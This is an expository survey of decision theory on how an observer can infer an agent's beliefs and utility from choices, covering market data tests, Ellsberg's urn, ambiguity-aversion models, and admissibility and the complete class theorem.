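Unequal holdings give bounds on her probability of rain. Suppose her utility is strictly concave, so that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before. If she holds more of the rain security than of the other at prices of 3 to 2, her marginal utility is lower when it rains. The last fraction in the formula is then greater than 1, so her probability of rain is above 0.6. If she holds less of the rain security at prices of 3 to 1, the fraction is less than 1, so her probability is below 0.75. An observer who sees both purchases can infer that her probability is between 0.6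 and 0.75.

In the opening example of a bet on rain, the range for the agent's probability depended on the utility function. Here the limits hold for every smooth, strictly concave utility function. The investor can choose how much money to have in each state, and the observer looks only at which state she puts more money in.

The actual amounts can narrow the range further. Say she holds 4 of the rain security and 1 of the dry at prices of 3 to 2, and 2 of the rain security and 3 of the dry at prices of 3 to 1. Her odds of rain must satisfy both

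$$\frac{p}{1-p}=1.5\,\frac{u'(1)}{u'(4)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p}{1-p}=3\,\frac{u'(3)}{u'(2)}.$$

So $u'(1)/u'(4)$ times $u'(2)/u'(3)$ must equal 2. Marginal utility falls more between 1 and 4 than between 2 and 3, so $u'(1)/u'(4)$ is the larger ratio and lies between $\sqrt2$ and 2. Her probability of rain is therefore between about 0.68 and 0.75. Logarithmic utility can't explain both purchases, because it gives a probability of 0.86 from one and 0.67 from the other. If we assume, as many applied economists do, that marginal utility is a power of wealth, only one power fits (about −0.39) and the probability is 0.72, though most of that precision comes from the assumed formula.

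The bounds also hold only if her utility is smooth and state-independent. If marginal utility suddenly halves at the amount she holds, equal holdings at prices of 3 to 2 are consistent with any probability from 0.43 to 0.75. If her utility is smooth but money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, the same purchase implies a probability of 3/7, by the rescaling argument of the previous section.

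### One belief and one utility function

Sometimes the bounds contradict each other. In an online appendix, Echenique and Saito give an example in which an investor buys two securities, A and B, on two occasions. When A costs 1.5 times as much as B, she buys 2 units of A and 1 of B. When the prices are equal, she buys 3 units of A and 4 of B. If A pays when it rains and B pays when it doesn't, and her utility function is concave and the same in both states, the first purchase implies that her probability of rain is at least 0.6 and the second implies that it is at most 0.5, so no single belief fits both purchases.

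The general condition comes from Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*. Each payment in the data belongs to one purchase and one state. Make a list of pairs of payments in which the first payment is larger than the second. Choose the pairs so that every state appears as often among the larger payments as among the smaller ones, and every purchase does too. For each pair, divide the price of the security behind the larger payment by the price of the security behind the smaller one. Echenique and Saito's axiom requires that the product of these ratios never exceeds 1:

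$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(\text{larger payment}_i)}{q(\text{smaller payment}_i)}\le 1.$$

This follows from the investor's first-order condition. For purchase $k$ and state $s$, the condition is $u'(x)=\lambda_k q/p_s$, where $\lambda_k$ is again the value of an extra coin. Concavity means that marginal utility at a larger payment is no higher than at a smaller one, so the ratio of the first to the second is at most 1, and so is any product of such ratios. When we multiply the ratios together, each $p_s$ and each $\lambda_k$ appears as often in the numerator as in the denominator, so they cancel and leave only prices. In the rain example the product is 3/2 × 1/1 = 1.5, which is the lower limit on the odds of rain divided by the upper limit.

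Echenique and Saito prove that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If the data satisfy it, there is a probability distribution over the states and an increasing, concave utility function for money that together make every purchase optimal. The condition can be tested without going through the enormous number of possible lists of pairs, because taking logarithms makes the first-order conditions linear, and a computer can then quickly check whether they have a solution.

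The condition also rules out some purchases that pass GARP. Suppose an investor buys 2 units of each security when the dry security costs twice as much as the rain security. When the prices become equal, she buys 8 units of the rain security and none of the dry. She has stopped buying the dry security even though it has become relatively cheaper and she has more to spend. The product here is 2. Since this list compares payments only within the same state, even a concave utility function that varied with the state could not explain the purchases. But Echenique and Saito show that a risk-averse person who thinks rain has a 50% chance could make these choices by following a rule other than expected utility.

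Concavity has testable consequences here, unlike in Afriat's setting. The appendix describes purchases that violate the condition but are optimal for someone who thinks the states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and values the tenth unit of money twice as much as any other, and so will gamble to reach ten units. The other essential assumption is that the investor's beliefs stay the same throughout. Echenique and Saito point out that if her prior can change from one purchase to the next, suitable priors will rationalise any purchases.

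Data that pass the test for expected utility may also fit other theories. With two states and two purchases, a data set fits expected utility exactly when it fits maxmin expected utility. With more purchases, a data set can fit one theory but not the other. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito applied the test to people and found that most subjects' choices fitted some utility function but did not respond to prices strongly enough to fit expected utility.

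### Larger and larger experiments

However many choices an observer sees, there will be some pairs of baskets whose ranking she can't infer. But Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2021) show in *Exact inference from finite market data* that for any particular pair between which the shopper isn't indifferent, some finite number of choices is enough to infer which basket the shopper prefers.

The argument is simplest when the observer offers pairs of baskets directly. Suppose the shopper strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. If her preferences are continuous, she also prefers some basket $x'$ with slightly less of every good than $x$ to some basket $y'$ with slightly more of every good than $y$. An experiment that covers the possible pairs more and more densely will eventually offer her such an $x'$ and $y'$, and she will choose $x'$. The assumption that more is better again lets the observer infer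 from this choice that she prefers $x$ to $y$, even if the observer has never offered her that pair.

For purchases at market prices, the proof is harder and needs more assumptions. One is a Lipschitz condition, which prevents the gap between two neighbouring indifference curves from being vastly wider in one place than in another. Kübler and colleagues find it surprising that the result fails without it, because no finite list of purchases can test whether the condition holds. They also prove a version for an observer who sees only market prices and what each person owned before trading. This version requires, among other things, that spending on different goods responds to income in sufficiently different ways.

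An analyst often wants to estimate all of an agent's preferences. She might take any preference relation that fits the first hundred choices, then any that fits the first thousand, and so on. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which these estimates must approach the agent's true preferences, whichever fitting relations the analyst picks.

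- The experiment must be exhaustive. The options have to come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the agent must eventually choose between every two options that the experiment uses.
- Preferences must be locally strict. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there must be options as close as we like to $x$ and $y$ of which the one near $x$ is strictly better. This excludes whole regions of indifference.
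- The set of preferences that the analyst considers must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

Chambers and colleagues show that estimates can go badly wrong without the requirement of a closed set. Suppose Bob chooses among numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger one, and the experiment never offers him 0 itself. A rival theory is that he likes 0 as much as 1, and that his utility falls steeply from there to a minimum at some tiny number and then climbs steadily. If the minimum is below the smallest number offered so far, the rival theory fits every choice. As Bob chooses between smaller numbers, the analyst can move the minimum closer to 0. Her estimates then converge to a preference on which 0 is at least as good as every other number. For any true preference, some sequence of perfectly fitting estimates converges to total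 indifference. An infinite data set would refute all of these theories, but no finite one refutes them all.

The method works even if Bob sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the analyst draws the choice problems at random, and Bob is more likely to choose the option he prefers than the other one. She can then pick the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. This estimate approaches his true preference as she observes more choices, even if she doesn't know how often he errs. Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of choices she needs when the set of possible preferences isn't too flexible, meaning that beyond some number of choice problems, it can't fit every possible pattern of answers. Expected-utility preferences meet this requirement.

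Recovering utility is harder than recovering preferences. Let $u$ be an agent's true utility function, and suppose that after $k$ choices the analyst reports the function $1+u/k$. Each report represents the agent's preferences perfectly. But as $k$ grows, the function approaches a constant, which represents an agent who is indifferent between all options. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, use an example of this kind to argue that a utility function can be unique up to scale and zero point and still be impossible to recover from finite data.

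Their solution is to use acts that give a lottery over sums of money in each state. The analyst sets the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and the largest to 1. They assume that the agent never prefers an act whose lotteries are worse in every state. Under these conditions, they prove that the fitted preferences approach the true ones for some sequence of finite experiments, and that the fitted utilities and beliefs then approach the true ones too. These are the beliefs that go with a state-independent utility function, so the theorem doesn't rule out the rescaled alternatives.

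Convergence may be slow. For noisy choices between options that each consist of $d$ amounts, Chambers and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/(2d)}$ after $n$ choices, assuming a limit on how steep the utility function can be. Halving this bound takes $4^d$ times as much data, which is 16 times as much when $d$ is 2 and 1,024 times when $d$ is 5. The true error may fall faster than the bound.

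### Markets with missing securities

So far we have assumed that the investor can buy a separate security for every state, but real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a security that pays off only if she loses her job in a recession. An observer who watches her buy shares and bonds therefore sees only a few of the trade-offs she would be willing to make. The observer may also see her demand only at prices close to today's.

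Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015), in *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, ask what an observer can learn about an investor who divides her wealth between consumption today and assets that pay off tomorrow. The observer knows how her demand responds to small changes in prices and wealth. He does not know her utility function, what she believes about the assets' payoffs and her other income, or how many states she considers possible.

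The first step is to recover the agent's utility function from how she trades consumption today against assets. This step assumes that she values consumption today and in every future state with the same function, and that the function is analytic. The shape of an analytic function on any small interval determines its shape everywhere, so local observations are enough. The recovery depends heavily on the assumption that her utility is analytic, which no real data could confirm.

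To recover her beliefs as well, they need a condition called linear independence. In each state, her utility is some function of the assets she holds. If the function for one state equals a weighted sum of the functions for other states, plus a constant, we can shift probability among those states without changing her demand for any asset. If no such combination exists for any states she might have in mind, her demand identifies her beliefs. When the condition fails, different beliefs can produce identical behaviour, as in these cases:

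- With quadratic utility, demand depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the payoffs. Two investors who agree about these but disagree about the chance of a crash hold the same assets.
- With logarithmic utility, one risky asset and no other future income, an investor who values the future as much as the present puts half of her wealth into the asset whatever she thinks it will pay. The logarithm of a payoff per unit times the number of units is the sum of their logarithms, so her beliefs about the payoff only add a constant to her utility.
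- With utility $-e^{-x}$, one riskless asset and an uncertain future income $e$, her beliefs affect her saving only through the average of $e^{-e}$. Somebody who is sure of an income of 1 saves as much as somebody who thinks that 0.5 and 2.05 are equally likely.

The investor's demand does identify her beliefs about the assets and about her other income if she can trade a riskless asset and her marginal utility rises without limit as her consumption approaches zero. As she borrows more, she gets closer to the point where her worst possible income would leave her with nothing. Her fear of that state comes to dominate her choices, which reveals how bad it is and how likely she thinks it is. Because her utility is analytic, her behaviour at moderate levels of borrowing is enough to reveal both. Polemarchakis had recovered beliefs and utility together in 1983, but only for investors with no other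 future income.

Kubler and Polemarchakis assume that the observer knows demand exactly at every price in some small region, which is an infinite amount of data. But they note that the beliefs that fit a finite list of purchases can converge as the list grows only if this kind of identification is possible. For example, if we observed a thousand more purchases by the logarithmic investor with one risky asset, we would learn nothing more about what she expects the asset to pay.

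### Rankings of information sources

An observer can also learn about an agent from what she wants to know. Information is useful to an expected-utility maximiser only if it could change what she does, so the value she puts on it depends on the decision she faces.

Suppose someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and we know she initially thinks rain is as likely as not. We offer her a forecast with three possible results, which would leave her probability of rain at 0, 0.3 or 1. We also offer two vaguer forecasts, one that doesn't distinguish the results 0 and 0.3, and one that doesn't distinguish 0.3 and 1. If she is indifferent between the full forecast and each of the vaguer ones, but prefers the full forecast to none, then one action must be best for her when the probability of rain is below 0.3 and the other when it is above 0.3. These three comparisons reveal her threshold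 even if we never see whether she carries the umbrella.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves a general version. If there are finitely many states, and only finitely many of the agent's actions are ever optimal, a finite number of rankings of information sources can reveal how many such actions she has and the beliefs at which each is best. The result depends on the assumption that she maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, which makes her expected utility piecewise linear in her beliefs, with a kink wherever she switches action. The theorem shows only that the right set of rankings exists for each decision problem. We found the umbrella threshold in three comparisons because one forecast happened to produce a probability of exactly 0.3. An observer who didn't know which forecasts to compare would have to search for the threshold.

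Rankings can't show how much is at stake. A threshold of 0.3 means that having the umbrella when it rains is worth 7/3 as much to her as not carrying it when it is dry, but she would rank every forecast the same way if both values doubled. Whitmeyer shows that a finite number of further facts about how much more utility she gets from one forecast than from another would fix the scale and determine her utility function, except for payoffs she gets regardless of what she does.

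So far we have assumed that we know her initial probability of rain. Whitmeyer proves that even if we don't, the rankings and utility differences fix the value she puts on any information source. But we can no longer infer from them the belief at which she takes the umbrella, only how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose a second woman initially gives rain a 10 per cent chance, and values having an umbrella in the rain 21 times as much as not having to carry one in dry weather. The forecast result that takes the first woman from 0.5 to her threshold of 0.3 takes the second from 0.1 to her own threshold of about 0.045. The two women rank all sources of information about the rain in the same order.

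## Choices when only some probabilities are specified

An expected-utility maximiser has a probability for every event, even if an observer can't work out what it is. People often know the probabilities of some events but have no idea about others. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn for which many people's bets don't fit any assignment of probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to the agent. She draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars.

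| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

Many people, including many laboratory subjects, would rather bet on red than on black, and on black-or-yellow than on red-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

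No single prior fits this pair of choices. All four bets have the same two prizes, so an expected-utility maximiser picks whichever bet she thinks more likely to win. If she prefers red to black, then $P(\text{red})>P(\text{black})$. If she prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, then

$$P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow}),$$

so $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$. State-dependent utility doesn't help either. If the prize is worth more to her when one colour comes up than when another does, we multiply each probability by the value of the prize in that state, and the same contradiction follows.

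The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, changing that shared outcome should not affect which act the agent prefers. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If we make both pay 100 on yellow, they become the bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, and many people reverse their preference.

Ellsberg (1961) introduced the urn in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, where he noted that if a person's bets were orderly enough, an observer could infer numerical probabilities from them and use these to predict some later decisions. He also tried his problems on other theorists, and Kopylov quotes the results in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms or said they would, while Savage went on violating them, "sadly but persistently".

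### Valuing a bet from below

In *Partially Specified Probabilities*, Lehrer (2012) developed a theory for agents in this position. A partially specified probability gives the probabilities of some events, or the averages of some quantities, and leaves the rest unspecified. For the urn, it gives red a probability of 1/3 and black-or-yellow a probability of 2/3. The agent considers every combination of bets with known averages that never pays more than the act, and values the act at the highest average among them.

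Suppose an act gives her a utility of 6 if the ball is red, 9 if it is black and 3 if it is yellow. A sure 3 plus a further 3 on red gives 6, 3 and 3, which is never more than the act gives and has an average of 3 + 3 × 1/3, or 4. No other combination of the events she has probabilities for has a higher average without giving more than the act on some colour. Those events don't separate black from yellow, so any combination of them gives the same utility on both colours, and that can be at most 3 because the act gives only 3 on yellow. The extra 6 on black therefore adds nothing to the act's value.

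*The induced capacity and Choquet integral monotone convergece* (2007) gives the formula for the case where the agent knows the probabilities of a family $\mathcal A$ of events. Let $f(s)$ be the utility of the act in state $s$, which we assume is never negative, and let $\mathbf 1_A$ be a bet that gives 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. The value is

$$V(f)=\sup\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i P(A_i)\;:\;\sum_i\lambda_i\mathbf 1_{A_i}\le f,\;\; A_i\in\mathcal A,\;\;\lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

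If the prize has utility 1 and no prize has utility 0, the urn bets have these values:

| Bet | Best approximation from below | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | the bet itself | 1/3 |
| Black | nothing | 0 |
| Yellow | nothing | 0 |
| Red or black | a bet on red | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | a bet on red | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | the bet itself | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as many people do.

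Lehrer uses the setting of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an act can give a lottery with known odds in each state. This lets the agent hedge. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets a ticket on black or a ticket on yellow. She then has an even chance of the prize whether the ball is black or yellow, so the mixture is worth 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, although each ticket alone is worth nothing to her. The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern rules this out, because it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either. Among acts that give the same utility on black as on yellow, the rule reduces to expected utility and independence still holds.

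The agent might instead know the average of some quantity. Say she learns that a ticket paying 2 on black and 1 on yellow pays 0.8 on average. A ticket paying 1 on either colour pays 2/3 on average. She can subtract the second average from the first to find that black has a probability of 2/15, which means there are 12 black balls.

A worst-case rule gives the same values for the urn. It values each act by its lowest expected utility across all priors that fit the information, which here are those that give red a probability of 1/3. For the act that gives 6, 9 and 3, the worst case is an urn without black balls, so the act's value is again 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 4.

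A combination of known quantities has the same average under every prior that fits the agent's information. If the combination never pays more than the act, its average can't exceed the act's expected utility under any of those priors, so the approximation is never higher than the worst case. With finitely many states, the best approximation equals the worst case if the agent may subtract known quantities as well as add them, by the duality theorem of linear programming. If she may only add them, she can end up with a lower value. In the example with 12 black balls, any positive amount of the ticket that pays 2 and 1 pays something on yellow, so she can't use it to approximate a bet on black from below. She would value that bet at 0, although only one prior fits her information and it gives black a probability of 2/15. The formula for events allows only addition, but it agrees with the worst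 case whenever the family of events is closed under complements, unions and intersections, as the urn's is.

### Probabilities for a small family of events

So far we have assumed that the agent believes red has a probability of 1/3. An observer can also try to recover that number from her choices, even if she has no probability for black. Kopylov calls the events to which she assigns probabilities risky, and calls an act risky if, for each outcome, the event that produces it is risky. He applies Savage's axioms only to risky acts, and proves that an agent satisfies the restricted axioms if and only if she ranks risky acts by expected utility. Her choices then determine a single probability for each risky event, and her utility function up to scale and zero point. Ellsberg's pair of choices doesn't conflict with this, because the theorem doesn't restrict choices that involve other acts.

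The risky events must form what Kopylov calls a mosaic, which has three properties:

- The event that is certain to happen is in the family.
- If an event is in the family, so is its complement.
- If some events in the family divide up all the states without overlapping, the union of any two of them is in the family.

The conditions that define a mosaic match what an agent can calculate from known probabilities. If she knows the probability of an event, she can subtract it from one to get the probability of the complement, and she can add the probabilities of events that don't overlap. She can't always work out the probability that two events both happen, and a mosaic doesn't have to contain their intersection. Kopylov gives an example with 100 balls, each black, green, red or yellow. The agent knows that 60 are black or green and that 60 are black or yellow. She can infer that the probability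 of drawing a red or green ball is 0.4. But she can't infer the probability of drawing a green ball, which is the overlap between black-or-green and red-or-green, because there could be anywhere from 0 to 40 green balls.

Besides forming a mosaic, the risky events must satisfy Savage's axiom that the states can be divided ever more finely. Here each piece must be a risky event, and so must its overlap with any other risky event we are considering. Ellsberg's urn has only four events with known probabilities, including the certain and impossible events, so it can't satisfy this axiom without another source of chance.

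We can toss a coin ten times and compare bets on the urn with bets on some of the 1,024 possible sequences, as we compared bets on rain with bets on lottery tickets. If the agent believes the stated odds, she values a bet on red like a bet on about 341 sequences. We can do the same with black, but the result might not be a probability. Suppose she values a bet on black like a bet on about 205 sequences, and a bet on yellow the same, but a bet on black-or-yellow like a bet on about 683. As fractions of 1,024, these are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.67, and the first two add up to 0.40 rather than 0.67.

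The observer can infer which events are risky from the agent's choices instead of deciding in advance. Kopylov adopts a test for this that Jiankang Zhang proposed, based on the sure-thing principle. An event is risky for the agent if changing an outcome that two acts share throughout the event never reverses her preference between them, and the same is true for the event's complement. Yellow fails this test for anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices. Red passes if she follows the worst-case rule, because whatever the shared outcome on red, she still compares the two acts by the lower of each act's outcomes on black and yellow. The events that pass always form a mosaic, though her choices may fit the axioms equally well on other families of events, even larger ones.

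Kopylov also proves a version for agents whose choices among risky acts violate expected utility, as in Allais's example. Their choices still determine a unique probability for each risky event if they always prefer a better chance of a better outcome. Financial mathematicians have applied the same restriction to risk measures. Regulators and banks use these measures to turn an uncertain financial position into one number, and usually require that positions with the same probability distribution get the same number. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, impose this requirement only on positions that depend on events for which there is no model uncertainty.

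### What the set of priors means

To deal with the events outside the family, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent's set of priors doesn't have to contain every prior that fits her information. Suppose she is sure that red has a probability of 1/3, and her priors put the probability of black anywhere from $l$ to $h$. She values a bet on black at $l$. She values a bet on red-or-yellow at $1-h$, since it wins unless the ball is black. So she makes Ellsberg's choices whenever

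$$l<\tfrac13<h.$$

An observer learns from those two choices only that her range extends on both sides of 1/3. To find its limits, we can compare the urn bets with bets on the coin sequences. If she values a bet on black as much as a known 20 per cent chance of the same prize, then $l$ is 0.2. If she also values a bet on yellow as much as a 20 per cent chance, the highest probability she considers for black is 2/3 − 0.2, or about 0.47. We don't need her utility function, because the prizes are the same on both sides of each comparison.

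Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, object that nothing in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory justifies calling this range the agent's beliefs, since the theory doesn't describe what she has been told. They include this information explicitly by having the agent compare pairs $(P,f)$, where $P$ is the set of probability distributions that her information allows and $f$ is an act. She might, for example, compare a bet on black in an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls with a bet on black in an urn about which she knows nothing. Under their axioms she selects some subset of $P$ and values the act by its lowest expected utility over that subset.

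With further axioms, Gajdos and colleagues show that she shrinks $P$ towards its centre, called the Steiner point and written $s(P)$. The value of an act is then

$$V(P,f)=\varepsilon\min_{p\in P}E_p[u(f)]+(1-\varepsilon)\,E_{s(P)}[u(f)],$$

where $E_p$ is the average under $p$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how much she dislikes imprecise information. At 0 she maximises expected utility with the central prior, and at 1 she considers only the worst case. For Ellsberg's urn, the central prior gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so a bet on black is worth $(1-\varepsilon)/3$ and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth $(2-\varepsilon)/3$. Every $\varepsilon$ above 0 produces Ellsberg's choices. An agent who values black like a known 20 per cent chance has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4.

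We can use another pair of urns to test whether she values bets only by their worst case. One has 100 balls that may be black or white, and the other has 100 balls that may be yellow, blue, green or red. With $\varepsilon=1$, a bet on black in the two-colour urn and a bet on red in the four-colour urn are both worth nothing to her. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, they are worth 0.30 and 0.15.

Gajdos and colleagues also define Beth as more averse to imprecision than Ann if, whenever Ann prefers a bet with precise odds to a bet with imprecise odds, Beth does too. They prove that this happens exactly when the set of priors Beth selects always contains the set Ann selects, even if the two have completely different utility functions. They describe Lehrer's theory as entirely subjective by comparison, because it represents the agent's revealed beliefs as a partially specified probability without linking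 them to the information she received.

### Incomplete judgements of likelihood

We could also start from the agent's judgements of likelihood. Alon and Lehrer (2014), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, consider an agent who judges some events at least as likely as others but doesn't compare every pair. They show that, under their axioms, there is a set of priors such that she judges $A$ at least as likely as $B$ exactly when every prior in the set gives $A$ at least as high a probability as $B$. If her set contains every prior that fits what she knows about the urn, she judges black-or-yellow more likely than red, but doesn't compare red with black.

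Their main axiom extends a standard condition called cancellation, which applies to a list of judgements that one event is at least as likely as another. If each state appears as often among the likelier events as among the less likely ones, then every judgement on the list must be a tie. Ellsberg's choices violate this condition if we read them as judgements that red is likelier than black and that black-or-yellow is likelier than red-or-yellow. Red, black and yellow each appear once on each side, yet neither judgement is a tie. An observer therefore can't read the agent's bets as judgements of likelihood. The agent may bet on red without having an opinion about whether red is likelier than black.

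Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues give the agent two preference relations, both derived from one set of priors. The first, which they call objectively rational, ranks one act above another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, so it leaves many pairs unranked. When she has to choose, she follows the second, which they call subjectively rational. This relation is complete and ranks acts by their lowest expected utility across the priors. It is the only one of the two that an observer can see from her choices alone.

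In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) does not require the agent to rank every pair of alternatives. His agent accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. If she has a ticket on red, she refuses to swap it for a ticket on black, because some of her priors favour red. She also refuses to swap black for red, whereas a worst-case agent would make that swap. So an observer who sees somebody keep a ticket on red should also find out whether she would give up a ticket on black before concluding that she prefers red.

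Incomplete preferences also bring back the problem of state-dependent utility. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and finds that the resulting preferences correspond to a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities. At least one member of the set pairs a probability with a utility function that doesn't depend on the state, but the others need not. He has to strengthen the state-independence axiom to get a set made up only of such pairs.

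### Telling caution from pessimism

If the agent believes the stated odds, we can use bets on the specified events to test whether she maximises expected utility. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 100 dollars at 1. Suppose she is indifferent between 12 dollars for certain and a bet on red, and between 40 dollars for certain and a bet on black-or-yellow. Then $u(12)=1/3$ and $u(40)=2/3$. An act that pays 100 on red and 12 otherwise is therefore worth 1/3 + 2/9, and an act that pays 12 on red and 40 otherwise is worth 1/9 + 4/9. Both come to 5/9, so she should be indifferent between them. If she isn't, either she doesn't maximise expected utility with the stated odds, or money is worth a different amount to her when the ball is red.

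Whether she bets on black depends on her attitude to missing information as well as her utility function and beliefs. Suppose we see only that she prefers red to black. She may have a single prior that gives black a probability of 0.2, or she may have no particular view about black and be cautious. Her choice between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow can distinguish these explanations. If she has the single prior, she gives red-or-yellow a probability of 0.8 and chooses it. If she chooses black-or-yellow instead, we can rule out every single prior, however pessimistic about black.

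Other kinds of pessimism could still explain these choices. For example, an agent may suspect that the organiser will fill the urn after seeing her bet, so as to make her lose. If she bets on black, she expects no black balls, and if she bets on red-or-yellow, she expects no yellow ones. She maximises expected utility with beliefs that depend on the act, but she values every act on the urn exactly as a worst-case agent does, so no set of choices among those acts can distinguish the two. We would have to change the situation, for instance by sealing the urn in front of her before she hears what the bets are. That should reassure the suspicious agent, but a worst-case agent still wouldn't know how many black balls there are.

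The same difficulty arises in identifying how cautious an agent is. Beth considers every possible mix of black and yellow, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4. Carol is certain that the organiser used at least 18 balls of each colour, and assumes the worst within those limits. For both, the probability of black ranges from 0.2 to about 0.47, so they make the same choices among all acts on this urn. But if we tell them that there are at least 20 balls of each colour, Beth's value for a bet on black rises from 0.2 to about 0.29, and Carol's to about 0.22. An observer who can vary the information, and who knows what kind of rule each follows, can therefore tell them apart.

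The choices might also come from an agent's attitude to risk rather than from her beliefs or caution about priors. She might think the three colours equally likely but treat risk differently when nobody has stated the odds. If she treats an unstated chance of 1/3 like a stated chance of 0.2, and an unstated chance of 2/3 like a stated chance of 0.53, she values the four bets in Ellsberg's problem exactly as Beth does.

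All these comparisons assume that an agent's preference between two bets doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational agent's preference can depend on this. On his view, a rational agent who lacks probabilities looks for a robust choice, one that holds up across the possibilities, and which choice is robust depends on the context. Such an agent may have good reason to violate the usual consistency conditions, so an observer can't simply combine her choices from different menus to infer one set of priors.

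## Unconstrained priors and behaviour that fits many beliefs

In the urn problems, the observer knew the stated odds for red. Suppose she now knows nothing about the agent's prior and may attribute any prior to the agent. For now, she still knows the agent's utilities and the outcome of each action in each state.

### Policies that no other policy beats

One policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, for every statistical procedure there is one that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every state.

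This result, the complete class theorem, is easiest to state when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose between policies at random. Under these conditions, as Demski explains in *Complete Class* (2018), every admissible policy maximises expected utility for some prior. Here is an example with two states, where $p$ is the probability of state 1 and the payoffs are utilities:

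| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | $10p$ |
| B | 0 | 10 | $10(1-p)$ |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A is optimal when $p$ is at least 1/2, and B when it is at most 1/2. C is never optimal, because the better of A and B is always worth at least 5 in expectation. Neither A nor B dominates C by itself, since each yields nothing in one of the states. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them yields 5 in expectation in both states, so the coin toss dominates C.

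To prove the theorem, we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the two states. Since an agent can also choose randomly between policies, the achievable points form a triangle with corners at A, B and C. If a policy is admissible, no achievable point lies above and to the right of it, so we can draw a straight line through it with every achievable point on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the prior. The line through A and B corresponds to $p = 1/2$, so A, B and every mixture of them are optimal under that prior.

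*On Experiments* (2025) describes picking an admissible policy as equivalent to picking a prior. That is too strong if it means a single prior, because an observer who sees the agent choose A learns only that $p$ is at least 1/2. The choice would reveal more about $p$ if the menu included a better compromise. For example, if C paid 6 in both states, an agent would choose it only if $p$ were between 0.4 and 0.6.

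### States with probability zero

Demski originally claimed that the admissible policies are exactly those that are optimal for a prior giving every state positive probability. A reader objected with a forecasting example. An agent reports a probability that a coin will land heads and loses the squared error of its report, so it does best to report its true probability. Reporting 0 is admissible, because every other report loses something when the coin lands tails. But reporting 0 is optimal only for a prior that gives heads probability zero.

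Demski conceded the point but suspected that his claim might hold when the agent has finitely many actions, and it does. The achievable area then has straight edges, so if the line through an admissible point is horizontal or vertical, we can tilt it slightly without cutting into the area. For example, if the agent can report only whole percentages, 0 is its best report whenever it gives heads a probability below 0.5 per cent.

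Priors that give some state zero probability also make the theorem's converse fail. An agent who is certain of state 1 is indifferent between A and an act that pays 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, even though the second act dominates A.

With infinitely many states, even the basic theorem can fail. Suppose an agent estimates an unknown quantity, which could be any number, from one measurement with normally distributed error. If its loss is the squared error, reporting the measurement is admissible. But no ordinary prior makes this optimal, because any such prior would pull the estimate towards the values it makes more probable. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, note that the classical theorems rely on strong assumptions of compactness and continuity. They prove a version without those assumptions by allowing infinitesimal probabilities,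 which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A policy is admissible if and only if it does at least as well as every other ordinary policy under some prior that gives each state at least an infinitesimal probability. The agent who always reports 0 meets this condition if it gives heads an infinitesimal probability.

Savage's own theory can also allow dominated choices when there are infinitely many states. *Savage Without Monotonicity* considers an event with positive probability that divides into infinitely many pieces, each with probability zero. This is possible because Savage didn't require probabilities to add up over infinite sequences. Suppose two acts differ only on this event, and the second is better on every piece, by amounts that shrink towards zero. For any positive number, however small, the second act is better by more than that number on only finitely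 many pieces, which together have probability zero. The gain in expected utility is therefore zero, and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

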